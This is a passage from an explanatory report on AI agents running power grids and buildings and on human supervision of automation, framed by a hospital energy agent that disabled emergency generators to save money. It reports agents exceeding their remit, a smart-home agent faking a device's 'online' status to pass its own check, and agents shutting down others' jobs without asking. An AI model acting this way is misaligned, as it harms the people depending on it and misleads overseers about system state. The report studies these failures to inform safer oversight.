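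The best plans in the 2010 study of cascade control also took no action in round 1. When the cascade was perfectly predictable, doing nothing at all served 78% of demand in the end, slightly more than the 75% served by a well-timed plan. When line failures were partly random, with more randomness in later rounds, the well-timed plan served about 42% of demand on average over 1,000 runs, while doing nothing served 8%. With a different assumption about the randomness, the figures were 32% and 5%.

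So waiting is risky unless the operator knows what to wait for. In both studies, the good timing came from simulating the cascade in advance, which an operator cannot do with an opaque system.

Restoring power too quickly can also make things worse. Suppose the hospital's technician gets one generator running and reconnects every circuit at once. Motors briefly draw several times their normal current when they start, and the refrigerators and air conditioners would all run at the same time because the spaces they cool have warmed up. The generator could overload and shut down, cutting the hospital's power again. Schläpfer and colleagues assume that a grid operator reconnects only 10 megawatts a minute for the first half hour and more than 80 a minute after an hour and a half. In simulations by Anghel and colleagues, lines that go back into service before the rest of the grid has recovered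 soon overheat and fail again. The section on accident investigations covers real interventions that did harm.

Even on day 8, with no outage in sight, the technician would have done better to phone someone first than to turn the three switches back without asking. If the lamps had meant maintenance, as the technician believed, an engine might have started while a colleague was working on it. The call would have taken a few minutes, and the window for correcting the error was weeks long.

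Pausing the agent is a safer first step because it requires little understanding and is easy to reverse. It prevents new errors while the operator investigates. However, it does not put the generators back in automatic mode, so they still won't start on their own if the power fails before the operator finds and fixes the problem.

AI can speed up part of the response. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines in under three seconds and leaves the choice to the operator, who has between a few minutes and several hours to decide. The researchers also tested the AI's switching plans on days when wind power differed from the forecast. More than 75% of the actions still helped, but a small share did much worse than taking no action. The operator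 therefore still has to check each suggestion, which takes time beyond the three seconds.

### The case for leaving people out

Perhaps people should not be involved in decisions they are too slow to make. Protection relays already disconnect equipment without human approval, and waiting for a person to approve each disconnection would destroy equipment. People can also be too slow in emergencies that unfold over minutes. *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019), from the US national laboratory PNNL, reports that a 2011 blackout in the US Southwest spread in 11 minutes, too fast for the operators to stop it. It says operators typically had to search a notebook or spreadsheet for the prepared scenario closest to what was happening. PNNL's experimental algorithm produced a response in milliseconds.

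The argument is right for fast loops. In *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen divide blackouts into a slow stage and a fast stage, in which operators and automatic systems have different roles.

However, automatic protection can also make a failure worse, because a relay protects its own equipment, and disconnecting that equipment can overload the rest of the grid. Wang and colleagues recount that in the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America, automatic protection shut down most of the power plants that were lost after the grid broke up. Automatic control can also be delayed. In *Modular Control of Discrete Event System for Modeling and Mitigating Power System* (2025), automatic controllers work together to stop a simulated cascade, and communication delays of one or two seconds between them increase the losses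 and sometimes make the control fail.

Still, engineers can trust a relay for good reasons that do not apply to an AI agent. A relay measures a few quantities, compares them with fixed limits and opens a circuit breaker. Engineers can write down in advance when it should act, test it under those conditions, and expect it to behave the same way next year. The hospital's agent can change hundreds of settings, in more combinations than anyone could test. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's AI Act assumes an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterward, whereas agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions.

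The system's freedom to act matters more here than whether it contains AI. A neural network that could only open one breaker would be much closer to a relay than to the hospital's agent, although engineers would still have to test how it responds to unusual measurements.

The hospital's transfer switches and generators already worked fast and without human help. The agent was not part of that process, but broke it by making a change that was not urgent. Keeping all three generators warm cost about $48 a day, so if the agent had been required to ask a person first and the answer had taken a whole day, the hospital would have lost about $48.

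## Simulated grids run partly by AI

The cascade simulations in the previous section include a slow human operator but no AI agent. Other researchers have simulated grids in which AI agents, or simple stand-ins for them, act without human supervision. These simulations can show how agents affect the grid and each other before anyone steps in.

### A game of generators and buyers

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, asked what happens to a grid as more of the companies on it adopt AI. Their working paper, from the US research organisation RAND, adapts a 2020 game with two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce. Load aggregators, which supply power to groups of customers, decide how much demand to take on. Every player's payoff has the same form:

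payoff = private gain − λ × |demand + losses − generation|

The private gain is a benefit for an aggregator and the production cost, as a negative number, for a generator. The rest is a penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand. The full penalty applies to everyone, regardless of who caused the mismatch, and λ is large enough that nobody can ignore it.

At each step, the game picks one player at random to change its setting, unless that player has lost its network connection. The player chooses action a with probability

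P(a) = e^(T × u(a)) / (sum of e^(T × u) over all the actions open to the player)

where u is the payoff from an action and T sets how reliably the player picks the best one. Good actions are much likelier than bad ones, but a bad one is never impossible.

An AI-enabled player chooses among all its possible settings. The others, who represent people working without AI, choose only among settings close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues gave the full range to equal numbers of generators and aggregators (1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 of each). In two further cases, they gave it to six generators alone or six aggregators alone. They ran each case 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

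The score is the total welfare of all the players, which is close to zero at best and otherwise negative. The table shows how far below zero the score is, scaled so that the case with one adopter of each kind equals 1.

| Players with the full range | Distance below zero | How the score behaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of each kind | 1 | Improves slowly |
| 3 of each kind | 1.1 | Improves quickly, then holds steady |
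| 6, 10 or 12 of each kind | Near the best in some runs, falling towards 300 in others | Improves quickly, but more runs fall as adopters are added |
| None | 65 | Improves quickly, then holds steady |

A player with the full range of moves occasionally makes a very large mistake. A generator producing 80 megawatts might drop to 10 in one step, where a restricted one might have dropped only to 75. The next player may be unable to correct the mistake because it is an aggregator when a generator is needed to close the gap, because it has reached its own limit, or because it makes another mistake. Restricted players also make mistakes, but these are small enough for the next few moves to correct.

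The restricted players steady the grid. But a grid with only restricted players settles well short of the best result, so a few players with a wide range are useful.

In separate runs, Tapia and colleagues gave adopters more turns than other players but limited every player to nearby settings. The score rose to a stable level regardless of the number of adopters, so speed alone did no harm. The paper includes no runs in which adopters are both faster than other players and free to choose any setting, which would be the closest match to the hospital's agent.

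### What the game leaves out

The result depends on a version of the game that does not fully match the original. The 2020 game settled at one stable level. Tapia and colleagues found a similar level in their version, but also a much better one near zero. They lacked the original code, so they could not say for certain why, but their parameters or starting conditions may have differed. Their main finding is that grids with many adopters fall from the better level to the worse one. If the better level exists only in their version, this fall could not happen in the original game.

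The "AI" is also only a rule for picking numbers. In the runs that went wrong, adopters could choose from a wider range of numbers than other players, but their judgment was no better because T was the same for everyone. Tapia and colleagues tested better judgment only in players with a restricted range. An AI system that had a wide range but rarely chose badly might do no damage.

Power lines in the game cannot overload, so a bad move cannot start a cascade of failures. It also shows up immediately in everyone's payoff, whereas the hospital agent's error looked like a saving until the storm.

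The simulated players only calculate payoffs, and the ones without AI keep the grid steady. A later RAND article described the result differently, saying that grid operators without AI "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves, but the game doesn't model anyone's understanding. The paper provides evidence about how far a player should be able to move in one step. It doesn't test whether people can follow what an AI agent does. It also recommends human oversight, which may be wise, but no run included an overseer.

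According to the same article, RAND researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. The hospital's agent does similar work, so keeping such agents out of buildings altogether would mean losing benefits like these.

### Agents that make the same move

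A grid can perform poorly even when each agent does what its owner wants. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, trained software agents to schedule household appliances in a simulation where the price of electricity rises with total demand. Each agent learned to cut its own household's costs. In a group of six, the highest total cost was more than double the highest under a central schedule.

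An example in the paper, with invented prices, shows why. Two households run an appliance at the same time, which pushes up the price, and each pays $500. If one moved to the other half of the day, their combined cost would fall from $1,000 to $800, including $300 for the inconvenience. But the household that moved would bear $550 of that, more than the $500 it pays now, so neither household moves.

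The agents began to take turns when Perera and colleagues added a bonus for those that gave up a little of their own advantage and lowered the price for others. A clearer display or an extra message would not help, because neither household has misunderstood anything. In a simplified two-player version, the bonus reduced costs for both sides even when only one side used it, although the side without it sometimes gained more.

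In the RAND game, more adopters eventually made things worse, while in this model even partial adoption helps. Both models are too simple to show how much AI a grid can handle, but they suggest that the number of agents matters less than what each one is built to do and how large a change it can make.

Agents that receive the same information also tend to act alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents sent jobs to two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, none of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs, and 17 groups sent every job to A. When the researchers redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one, nine groups completed all eight jobs, although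 the overall share of jobs sent to A hardly changed.

Agents on a grid would share many signals. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) warns that large power users who rely on the same forecasts of peak demand may act at the same time, which could reduce the benefit to the grid. In a hypothetical case from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), shopping agents all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which then raises its price, so they all switch to the next one.

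Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe how AI agents trading power could drive up its price. A mildly encouraging forecast leads several agents to buy, the price rises, other agents buy because it is rising, and news of the rise brings in more buyers. They also describe how agents that learn to coordinate by trial and error can develop their own signals, which are efficient but which people cannot read, even with a dashboard. An operator might see that the voltage is steady without knowing what keeps it steady or what would disrupt it. Darius and colleagues built these scenarios from earlier research and did not simulate them, so they are possibilities to look for.

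### Household agents in a power cut

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models ran a house during power outages. The house's devices were simulated, but they were controlled through Home Assistant, software that millions of real homes use. An electric car powered the house while the grid was down, and the household needed at least 30% of the car's battery in case it had to evacuate. Nine models each faced outages with four hours' warning, one hour's warning and no warning, under two sets of instructions. Each combination of model, warning time and instructions was run 15 times, for a total of 810 runs.

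The researchers wrote the original instructions, a short list of steps modelled on how a grid operator restores a network. A program then tuned them using simulated practice homes, and the result was longer and more detailed. With the tuned instructions, six of the nine models clearly saved more battery and clearly served less of the demand from critical devices, such as breathing machines and heating. The loss of service was greatest for a model called qwen3.8-27b:

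| Warning before the outage | Critical demand met, original → tuned | Battery left, original → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 100% → 84% | 38% → 42% |
| 1 hour | 77% → 55% | 16% → 24% |
| None | 75% → 47% | 7% → 16% |
| Average | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% |

Before tuning, the model served all the critical demand when given four hours' warning, and kept more battery charge than an evacuation required. With the tuned instructions, it left 16% of that demand unserved to gain four percentage points of charge that the household probably did not need. This tradeoff is easier to defend with less warning, but the average battery level was still below 30%. The hospital's agent made a similarly bad tradeoff.

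Some runs went wrong in stranger ways. One agent switched off the fridge, although it was listed as critical. Another found that the smart plug for a television had not reconnected after the outage. It sent a message that changed the plug's status to "online", then took that status as proof that the plug was working. This hardly matters for a television, but if the hospital's agent did the same with the generators, the dashboard would show all three as ready whether or not they were. Even an operator who checked it carefully would not see the problem.

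Other agents did too little. One concluded that the car should charge before the outage, wrongly decided that it had no tool for this, and wrote a recommendation instead. Another applied a rule against charging the car during an outage even though the power had come back.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a hospital. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez call their models medium to large, but they are small compared with the leading models of late 2026, which might well leave the fridge on. Testing small models is still sensible because some of them can run on a computer inside the house when the internet is down. All the results come from one test house. No person supervised the agents, so the study cannot show whether a resident would have noticed that the fridge was off.

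### Teams that share a task

More capable models do not necessarily make safer teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents built on the same model. The team had one manager and eight programmers, and the programmers could not message each other.

The main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patient records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of the cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so no program can meet both goals. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, while a budget of $1,000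 per patient covers only 14 treatments.

The researchers ran each combination of model and team about 30 times, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with a team than with a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a company that tests one agent does not learn how a team of the same agents will behave, and testing the team on a different task may not help much either.

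Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers allowed for those differences in behaviour. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

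The hospital's technician did much the same thing by leaving the warning lamps to the control room.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. Together, these changes raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points on average. Nobody at the hospital had a comparable responsibility for knowing whether the generators would start when needed.

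The result is harder to interpret because the goals conflict, and a team that misses more cases usually also spends less. Calling this a failure assumes that the single agent balanced the goals correctly. That seems fair if every missed case is fatal, as the instructions stated, but the gap would probably differ in a task where both goals could be met.

### Agents that serve different people

Agents on a grid will often work for different owners, like the hospital's agent and its neighbour's in the earlier example. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves everybody with groups where each person has a separate agent. It uses five models and 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a fully booked clinic, and group orders for meals and trips.

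In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight on a budget too small for all the jobs. A single agent built on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. As groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 82% to 25% for one model and from 66% to 10% for another.

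Agents built on some of the other models shut down or shrank other people's jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher. A good total can therefore hide harm to individual users, as the energy total did at the hospital.

The group orders show a clear coordination failure. One person makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed orders, but the message had reached its working context in time in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then replayed failed runs. Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of its replays with no changes, and in 73% when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

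In the clinic, having the relevant facts was often not enough for an agent to book an urgent patient in time. An urgent patient could get an appointment only if the agent moved someone else's routine one. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70% of cases and a single agent in 85%. For 57% of the patients the separate agents missed, the booking agent already had every relevant fact. Most often, it booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. New instructions, including a firm rule to see urgent patients the same day, raised the separate agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%. The single agent succeeded in 84% without those instructions.

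Both problems were present at the hospital, where the control room never heard about the warning lamps and no rule made them urgent.

Some of the more detailed findings are less reliable than the scores. Software calculated the scores from activity logs, but a Claude model judged whether agents had agreed to lose their jobs, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's. Using a single agent is also not always safer than using several, since one agent disabled all three generators by itself.

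### From a simulation to a control room

Simulation is good for comparing designs. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez replayed the same outages with both sets of instructions, so the instructions probably caused the difference in battery use. A real hospital could not run this test, because it would have to cut off its own power 810 times.

Simulation is much less useful for estimating how often something will go wrong, because the designers decide how many problems to include. Every smart-home run contained at least one faulty device, and every sepsis run contained two goals that no program could meet, so the failure rates in these studies are for runs with those problems.

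A simulated grid can also differ from the real one in ways that matter to its operators. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of AI methods for rerouting power, lists the gap between test grids and real grids as a significant remaining challenge. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) gives examples from work with Germany's transmission companies, using data from 71 past days. Some lines in the data did not correspond to anything an operator could switch, and the model left out some operating limits. The operators also pointed out that some proposed actions might not be worth the effort of, for example, coordinating with power station staff, a step that simulated equipment does not require.

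There is little experience from real control rooms to check the simulations against. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) described AI decision support in control rooms as still at an early stage. GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and lets them choose. Its use will provide some evidence about AI that advises operators, but little about agents that act without approval.

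Testing the hospital's agent on a simulated campus first would still be worthwhile. If the agent never disabled the generators in 1,000 simulated months, the chance of it disabling them in any one month would probably be below 0.3%, provided the real campus behaved like the simulated one. But the engineers would probably build the simulation from the campus equipment list. If that list still had a generator's heater under the wrong label, the simulated generator would start even with the heater off, and the agent would pass the test.

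## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Psychologists were studying how operators supervise automation long before AI agents existed. Much of their later work tests, directly or indirectly, the argument Bainbridge (1983) made about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*.

### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which leaves operators to do the rest and monitor the machine. Bainbridge mainly argues that the easy, routine work prepared operators for difficult cases, so automating it makes those cases harder to handle.

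Manual control skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may be a beginner again when taking over. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners swing back and forth around the target. Unskilled operators also have trouble telling whether the plant is misbehaving or their last correction was too strong. The takeover is also likely to be difficult, since people usually take over because something has gone wrong.

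Operators also gradually forget how the plant works. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and watching the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack that experience.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. An operator who is already controlling the process has worked out what is likely to happen next and how to respond. Building this picture takes time, which operators don't have if they must act as soon as an alarm sounds. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

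Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay proper attention to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making people keep a log does not guarantee attention, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. The hospital's technician noted the same warning lamps on three visits.

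The last step in Bainbridge's argument is that the operator has an impossible task. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule them.

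This step does not hold for many AI agents, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Anyone who knew what the hospital's generators were for could have seen the mistake by reading the line about them, so the operator did not need to repeat the agent's search.

### Watching for rare failures

How well people monitor reliable automation depends on what else they have to do. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation of constant and variable reliability. After about 20 minutes, people supervising the constant-reliability automation were substantially worse at detecting failures than those supervising the variable kind. The researchers attributed this to complacency. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with both kinds. The hospital's operator was in the less favourable position, with other work to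 do and a dashboard that looked much the same every day.

A later experiment in a driving simulator found a decline even when people had nothing else to do. Sixty licensed drivers, with an average age of about 20, took part for course credit. They sat for 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself. Every two or four seconds they passed a car waiting at a junction, and they had to press a button if it stuck out into their lane, as about one in 19 did.

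The drivers detected fewer of the dangerous cars after the first ten minutes, and their performance did not recover. They also did worse when cars appeared every two seconds instead of every four, and when the drivers could not predict which side of the road the next car would be on. They reported high workload and stress, even though their own car drove itself.

These results suggest that watching is tiring as well as dull. If boredom alone caused the decline, a busier version of the task should have helped. Managers might therefore be wrong to give a bored supervisor more to watch. The experiment does not show whether a different kind of work would help, because the busier version only added more watching.

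The driving task was also harder than most control-room monitoring. Each waiting car was visible for about a third of a second, so a brief lapse in attention was enough to miss it. A control-room warning usually stays lit until somebody deals with it, and the hospital's lamps were lit for more than three weeks. Bainbridge's half-hour limit is therefore most worrying for signals that disappear. When a list of changes stays available on the screen, the greater risk is that the operator never opens it.

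In another way, the driving task was too easy, because a dangerous car appeared every 38 or 75 seconds on average, while the hospital's operator might have gone months without seeing a dangerous change. People often miss the first failure of an automated system and catch more of the later ones. Most experiments present several failures in one session, so their detection rates are probably too high for an operator who has never seen the system fail.

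### Keeping track of the system

Situation awareness means knowing a system's present state, what that state means and where the system is heading. In an experiment published in 1995, a navigation task was automated with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. When the program failed, people made decisions more slowly, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

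The effects of automation also depend on which part of the task is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with 30 people. Having the computer carry out actions helped most while everything worked, but people who no longer carried out actions themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. When the computer chose between options, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, but their performance improved only slightly.

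Automation can improve awareness, at least for a while, by giving people more time to look around. This benefit tends to disappear when other tasks take up that time. If a hospital introduces an energy agent to free its operator for other duties, the operator will probably know less about what the energy system is doing.

Sharing the work between people and a computer can make performance worse. In the same experiment, they did significantly worse when they drew up the options together than when either did so alone. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer advice made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

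The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing different degrees of automation. The degree is low if a system only filters information and high if it also interprets the information, chooses an action and carries it out. The meta-analysis found that more automation helps while it works and does more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise this result of their earlier work as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

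The meta-analysis measured this with rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A value of +1 would mean that a measure always rose with the degree of automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |
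| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in normal operation is the clearest result. The evidence on situation awareness is mixed, with five experiments finding a loss, four no effect and two a gain. The drop in workload was not statistically significant. The figures also give little indication of how large these effects are, because few of the experiments reported effect sizes and the meta-analysis instead ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. A correlation of −0.34 therefore indicates how consistently people did worse after a failure, whether the delay was one second or one minute.

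In the meta-analysis, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90 across the step from automation that interprets information to automation that chooses an action. Only two of the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this step measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. One appears in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, which describes the earlier evidence as few studies with mixed results. The correlation seems a strong reason to leave the choice of action to a person, and that recommendation may be right, but it needs support from more than two experiments.

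### Taking back control

Researchers can use partly self-driving cars to measure how long people need to take over from automation. In one US study, an automated driving system asked drivers to resume control, and researchers separately recorded when drivers physically took over, where they looked and when they had steadied the car. After the physical takeover, driving took 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 400 to 670 metres in that time.

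Drivers therefore react much faster than they recover. The formula for intervention delay given earlier assumes that an operator understands the situation before acting, but a driver has to steer immediately and work out the situation while steering. A takeover time that ends when the driver's hands reach the wheel leaves out those 15 to 25 seconds of recovery. Even a measure that includes them may be too short, because a driver can hold a lane well without having noticed a motorcycle behind the car.

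*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concludes that drivers have worse situation awareness than in manual driving if they do other things while the automation is on. They are more likely to do so in a highly automated car, where they can look away, than with adaptive cruise control, which still requires them to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies find a workload similar to that of manual driving, while others find a less suitable one.

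Takeover experiments of this kind begin timing when the car signals for help. The hospital's agent sent no such signal because nothing was wrong according to its objective. The results therefore apply to the outage, when the failure was obvious, but not to the 24 days in which nobody noticed it.

The times would also be longer in a control room, because a grid operator has to piece together the situation from many screens, while a driver can see most of it through the windscreen. The 15 to 30 minutes before a shift that Bainbridge describes are a better guide to how long this takes, though that figure comes from working practice, not an experiment.

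### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most of these experiments tested students on simplified tasks. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data could support design decisions for complex workplaces. They then tested the idea with professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews of three people worked with a computer system that helped them carry out written procedures. The system had four settings, from manual to highly automated, and each crew used all four. In every scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the computer could not continue with the procedure. The crew was supposed to close a second valve to solve the problem.

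Jamieson and Skraaning found that more automation had no effect on the crews' workload or on how well they handled the failure, and that it increased their situation awareness. If the results of the meta-analysis applied here, the crews should have done worse with more automation.

Wickens and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that this was a fair test. A valve in the plant failed, but the computer system still worked and might reasonably have helped the crew deal with the valve. The experiment did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could not show a trade-off between normal operation and failure. With only eight crews, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

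The strongest objection from Wickens and colleagues concerns how the experiment measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been. But someone can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open, and only the second kind of knowledge helps during a failure. They also pointed out that the operators felt more out of touch with the process when it was more automated.

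Another critic argued that the later failures would not have surprised anyone, because every scenario included a stuck valve. The critic still accepted a broken valve as a realistic test. To the operator, automation that cannot continue has failed, whichever part is broken.

Skraaning and Jamieson defended the experiment. They added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting an effect, and again found none. They said the crews had not simply learned the answer, since some failed to discover it and the others varied in how long they took to apply it. They had asked about awareness afterwards because pausing a realistic simulation to question people disrupts their work. They thought unfamiliarity with the new system might explain the operators' own ratings.

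The lack of an effect on performance is hard to attribute to chance, given the larger dataset. The awareness result is less convincing because a rating given after the event cannot show what an operator knew while the valve was stuck. The evidence suggests that professional crews can work with a lot of automation without becoming worse at handling this kind of failure.

The experiment has limited implications for AI agents because the computer followed a written procedure that the crew could read, so the operators had a good idea of what it would do next. The hospital's operator had no such document. An agent that plans its own actions could leave a trained crew with much less understanding of the situation, even at the same degree of automation.

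### Laboratory failures and real ones

The disagreement about the valve raised the question of what counts as an automation failure. Partly in response, Skraaning and Jamieson wrote *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that definitions have been either too narrow or too broad and illustrates the problem with three aviation incidents.

The narrow definition of automation failure covers a function that stops working or gives a wrong answer for no apparent reason. In a typical experiment, a program that warns air traffic controllers about converging aircraft misses some of them at random. Skraaning and Jamieson add systemic failures, in which the automation works as its designers intended but receives false information, meets conditions the designers did not foresee, or masks a fault by compensating for it. They also include breakdowns between people and machines, such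 as a system that enters a mode its operator does not know about.

Bainbridge had already described how an automatic controller can hide a developing fault, counteracting it so well that no trend appears on the display until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

The hospital agent's failure counts as systemic because the agent followed its instructions and no component broke. Experiments rarely include such failures. One review sorted 93 simulated failures from research on automated driving into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories. In 82 of them, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Only two studies used systemic failures.

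None of the fifteen commentaries on the 2024 article defended the usual laboratory failures as representative, but the commentators disagreed about what to do instead. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should focus on what the display shows people about the automation, both when the automation fails and when it works as designed but still causes trouble. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that designers need to know how systems fail before they can decide what a display should show.

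The hospital example gives some support to both sides. A display that put "all emergency generators disabled" at the top would have prevented the harm, but its designer would have needed to foresee that an agent might treat standby generators as waste.

A more serious objection to the new categories is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to each. If operators are equally slow to notice a broken sensor and a badly chosen objective, the results of experiments on one should apply reasonably well to the other. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledge this gap and have begun simulator experiments with nuclear operators to see whether systemic failures cause particular difficulty.

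Experiments with simple failures could mislead in either direction. Random failures may make people look worse at supervising automation than they are, because there is no pattern to learn. Real workers learn when a system tends to be unreliable and watch it more closely at those times. An air traffic controller, for instance, might know that a warning program struggles in certain conditions.

But participants in an experiment are told, or soon learn, that failures are coming. And when a warning fails to appear, they can still see the problem on the screen, such as two aircraft getting closer, whereas the hospital's screen showed the error as a success. For failures like the hospital's, laboratory detection rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

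### From students to grid operators

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 tested students, three tested experts, and one tested air force personnel who were new to the task. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

One of the three experiments involved 20 experienced air traffic controllers and a program that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the program than without it when it was reliable. They did somewhat worse with it when it was unreliable, though that difference was small enough to have arisen by chance. The NRC collects results from both licensed operators and novices for its estimates of human error, and considers that each group has strengths and weaknesses as a source.

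| People in the experiments | What they share with grid operators | Important differences |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Basic limits of attention and memory | Little knowledge of the system, and no real consequences |
| Drivers | Having to take over from automation at short notice | Recovery in seconds, and usually no colleagues to consult |
| Air traffic controllers | Long training and responsibility for a shared network | Aircraft conflicts are easier to see than an overloaded grid |
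| Nuclear crews | Control room teams with simulator training | Heavy reliance on written procedures |

Nuclear crews look like the closest match, but their reliance on procedures is an important difference. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) describe grid operators at the French transmission company RTE. These highly trained engineers must adapt to each situation instead of repeating prepared responses. When they foresee a problem, they mostly use their experience to look for solutions by hand, and they test them in a simulation before acting. Learning to operate a different part of the grid can take months.

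These operators still practise the difficult part of the job, so they are not yet in the position that Bainbridge described. An experiment might find that they handle a failed AI assistant very well, but the result could be out of date ten years later if their successors have always worked with one. Marot and colleagues, who want to build such an assistant, name over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, but their proposal includes no experiment.

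The hospital's operator and technician are probably more like the students than the licensed nuclear crews. They may know their building well, but few hospitals have a full simulator in which staff can practise supervising an energy agent, so the nuclear crews' success is only weak evidence that hospital staff would do as well.

The automation in all of these experiments was also simpler than an AI agent. It kept a car in its lane, recommended a decision or stepped through a procedure, and people could usually say what it was meant to be doing. An agent that changes hundreds of settings a day is harder to follow, which is some reason to expect slower detection and recovery, but we can't estimate how much slower from these experiments. The next section discusses whether explanations from the agent would help.

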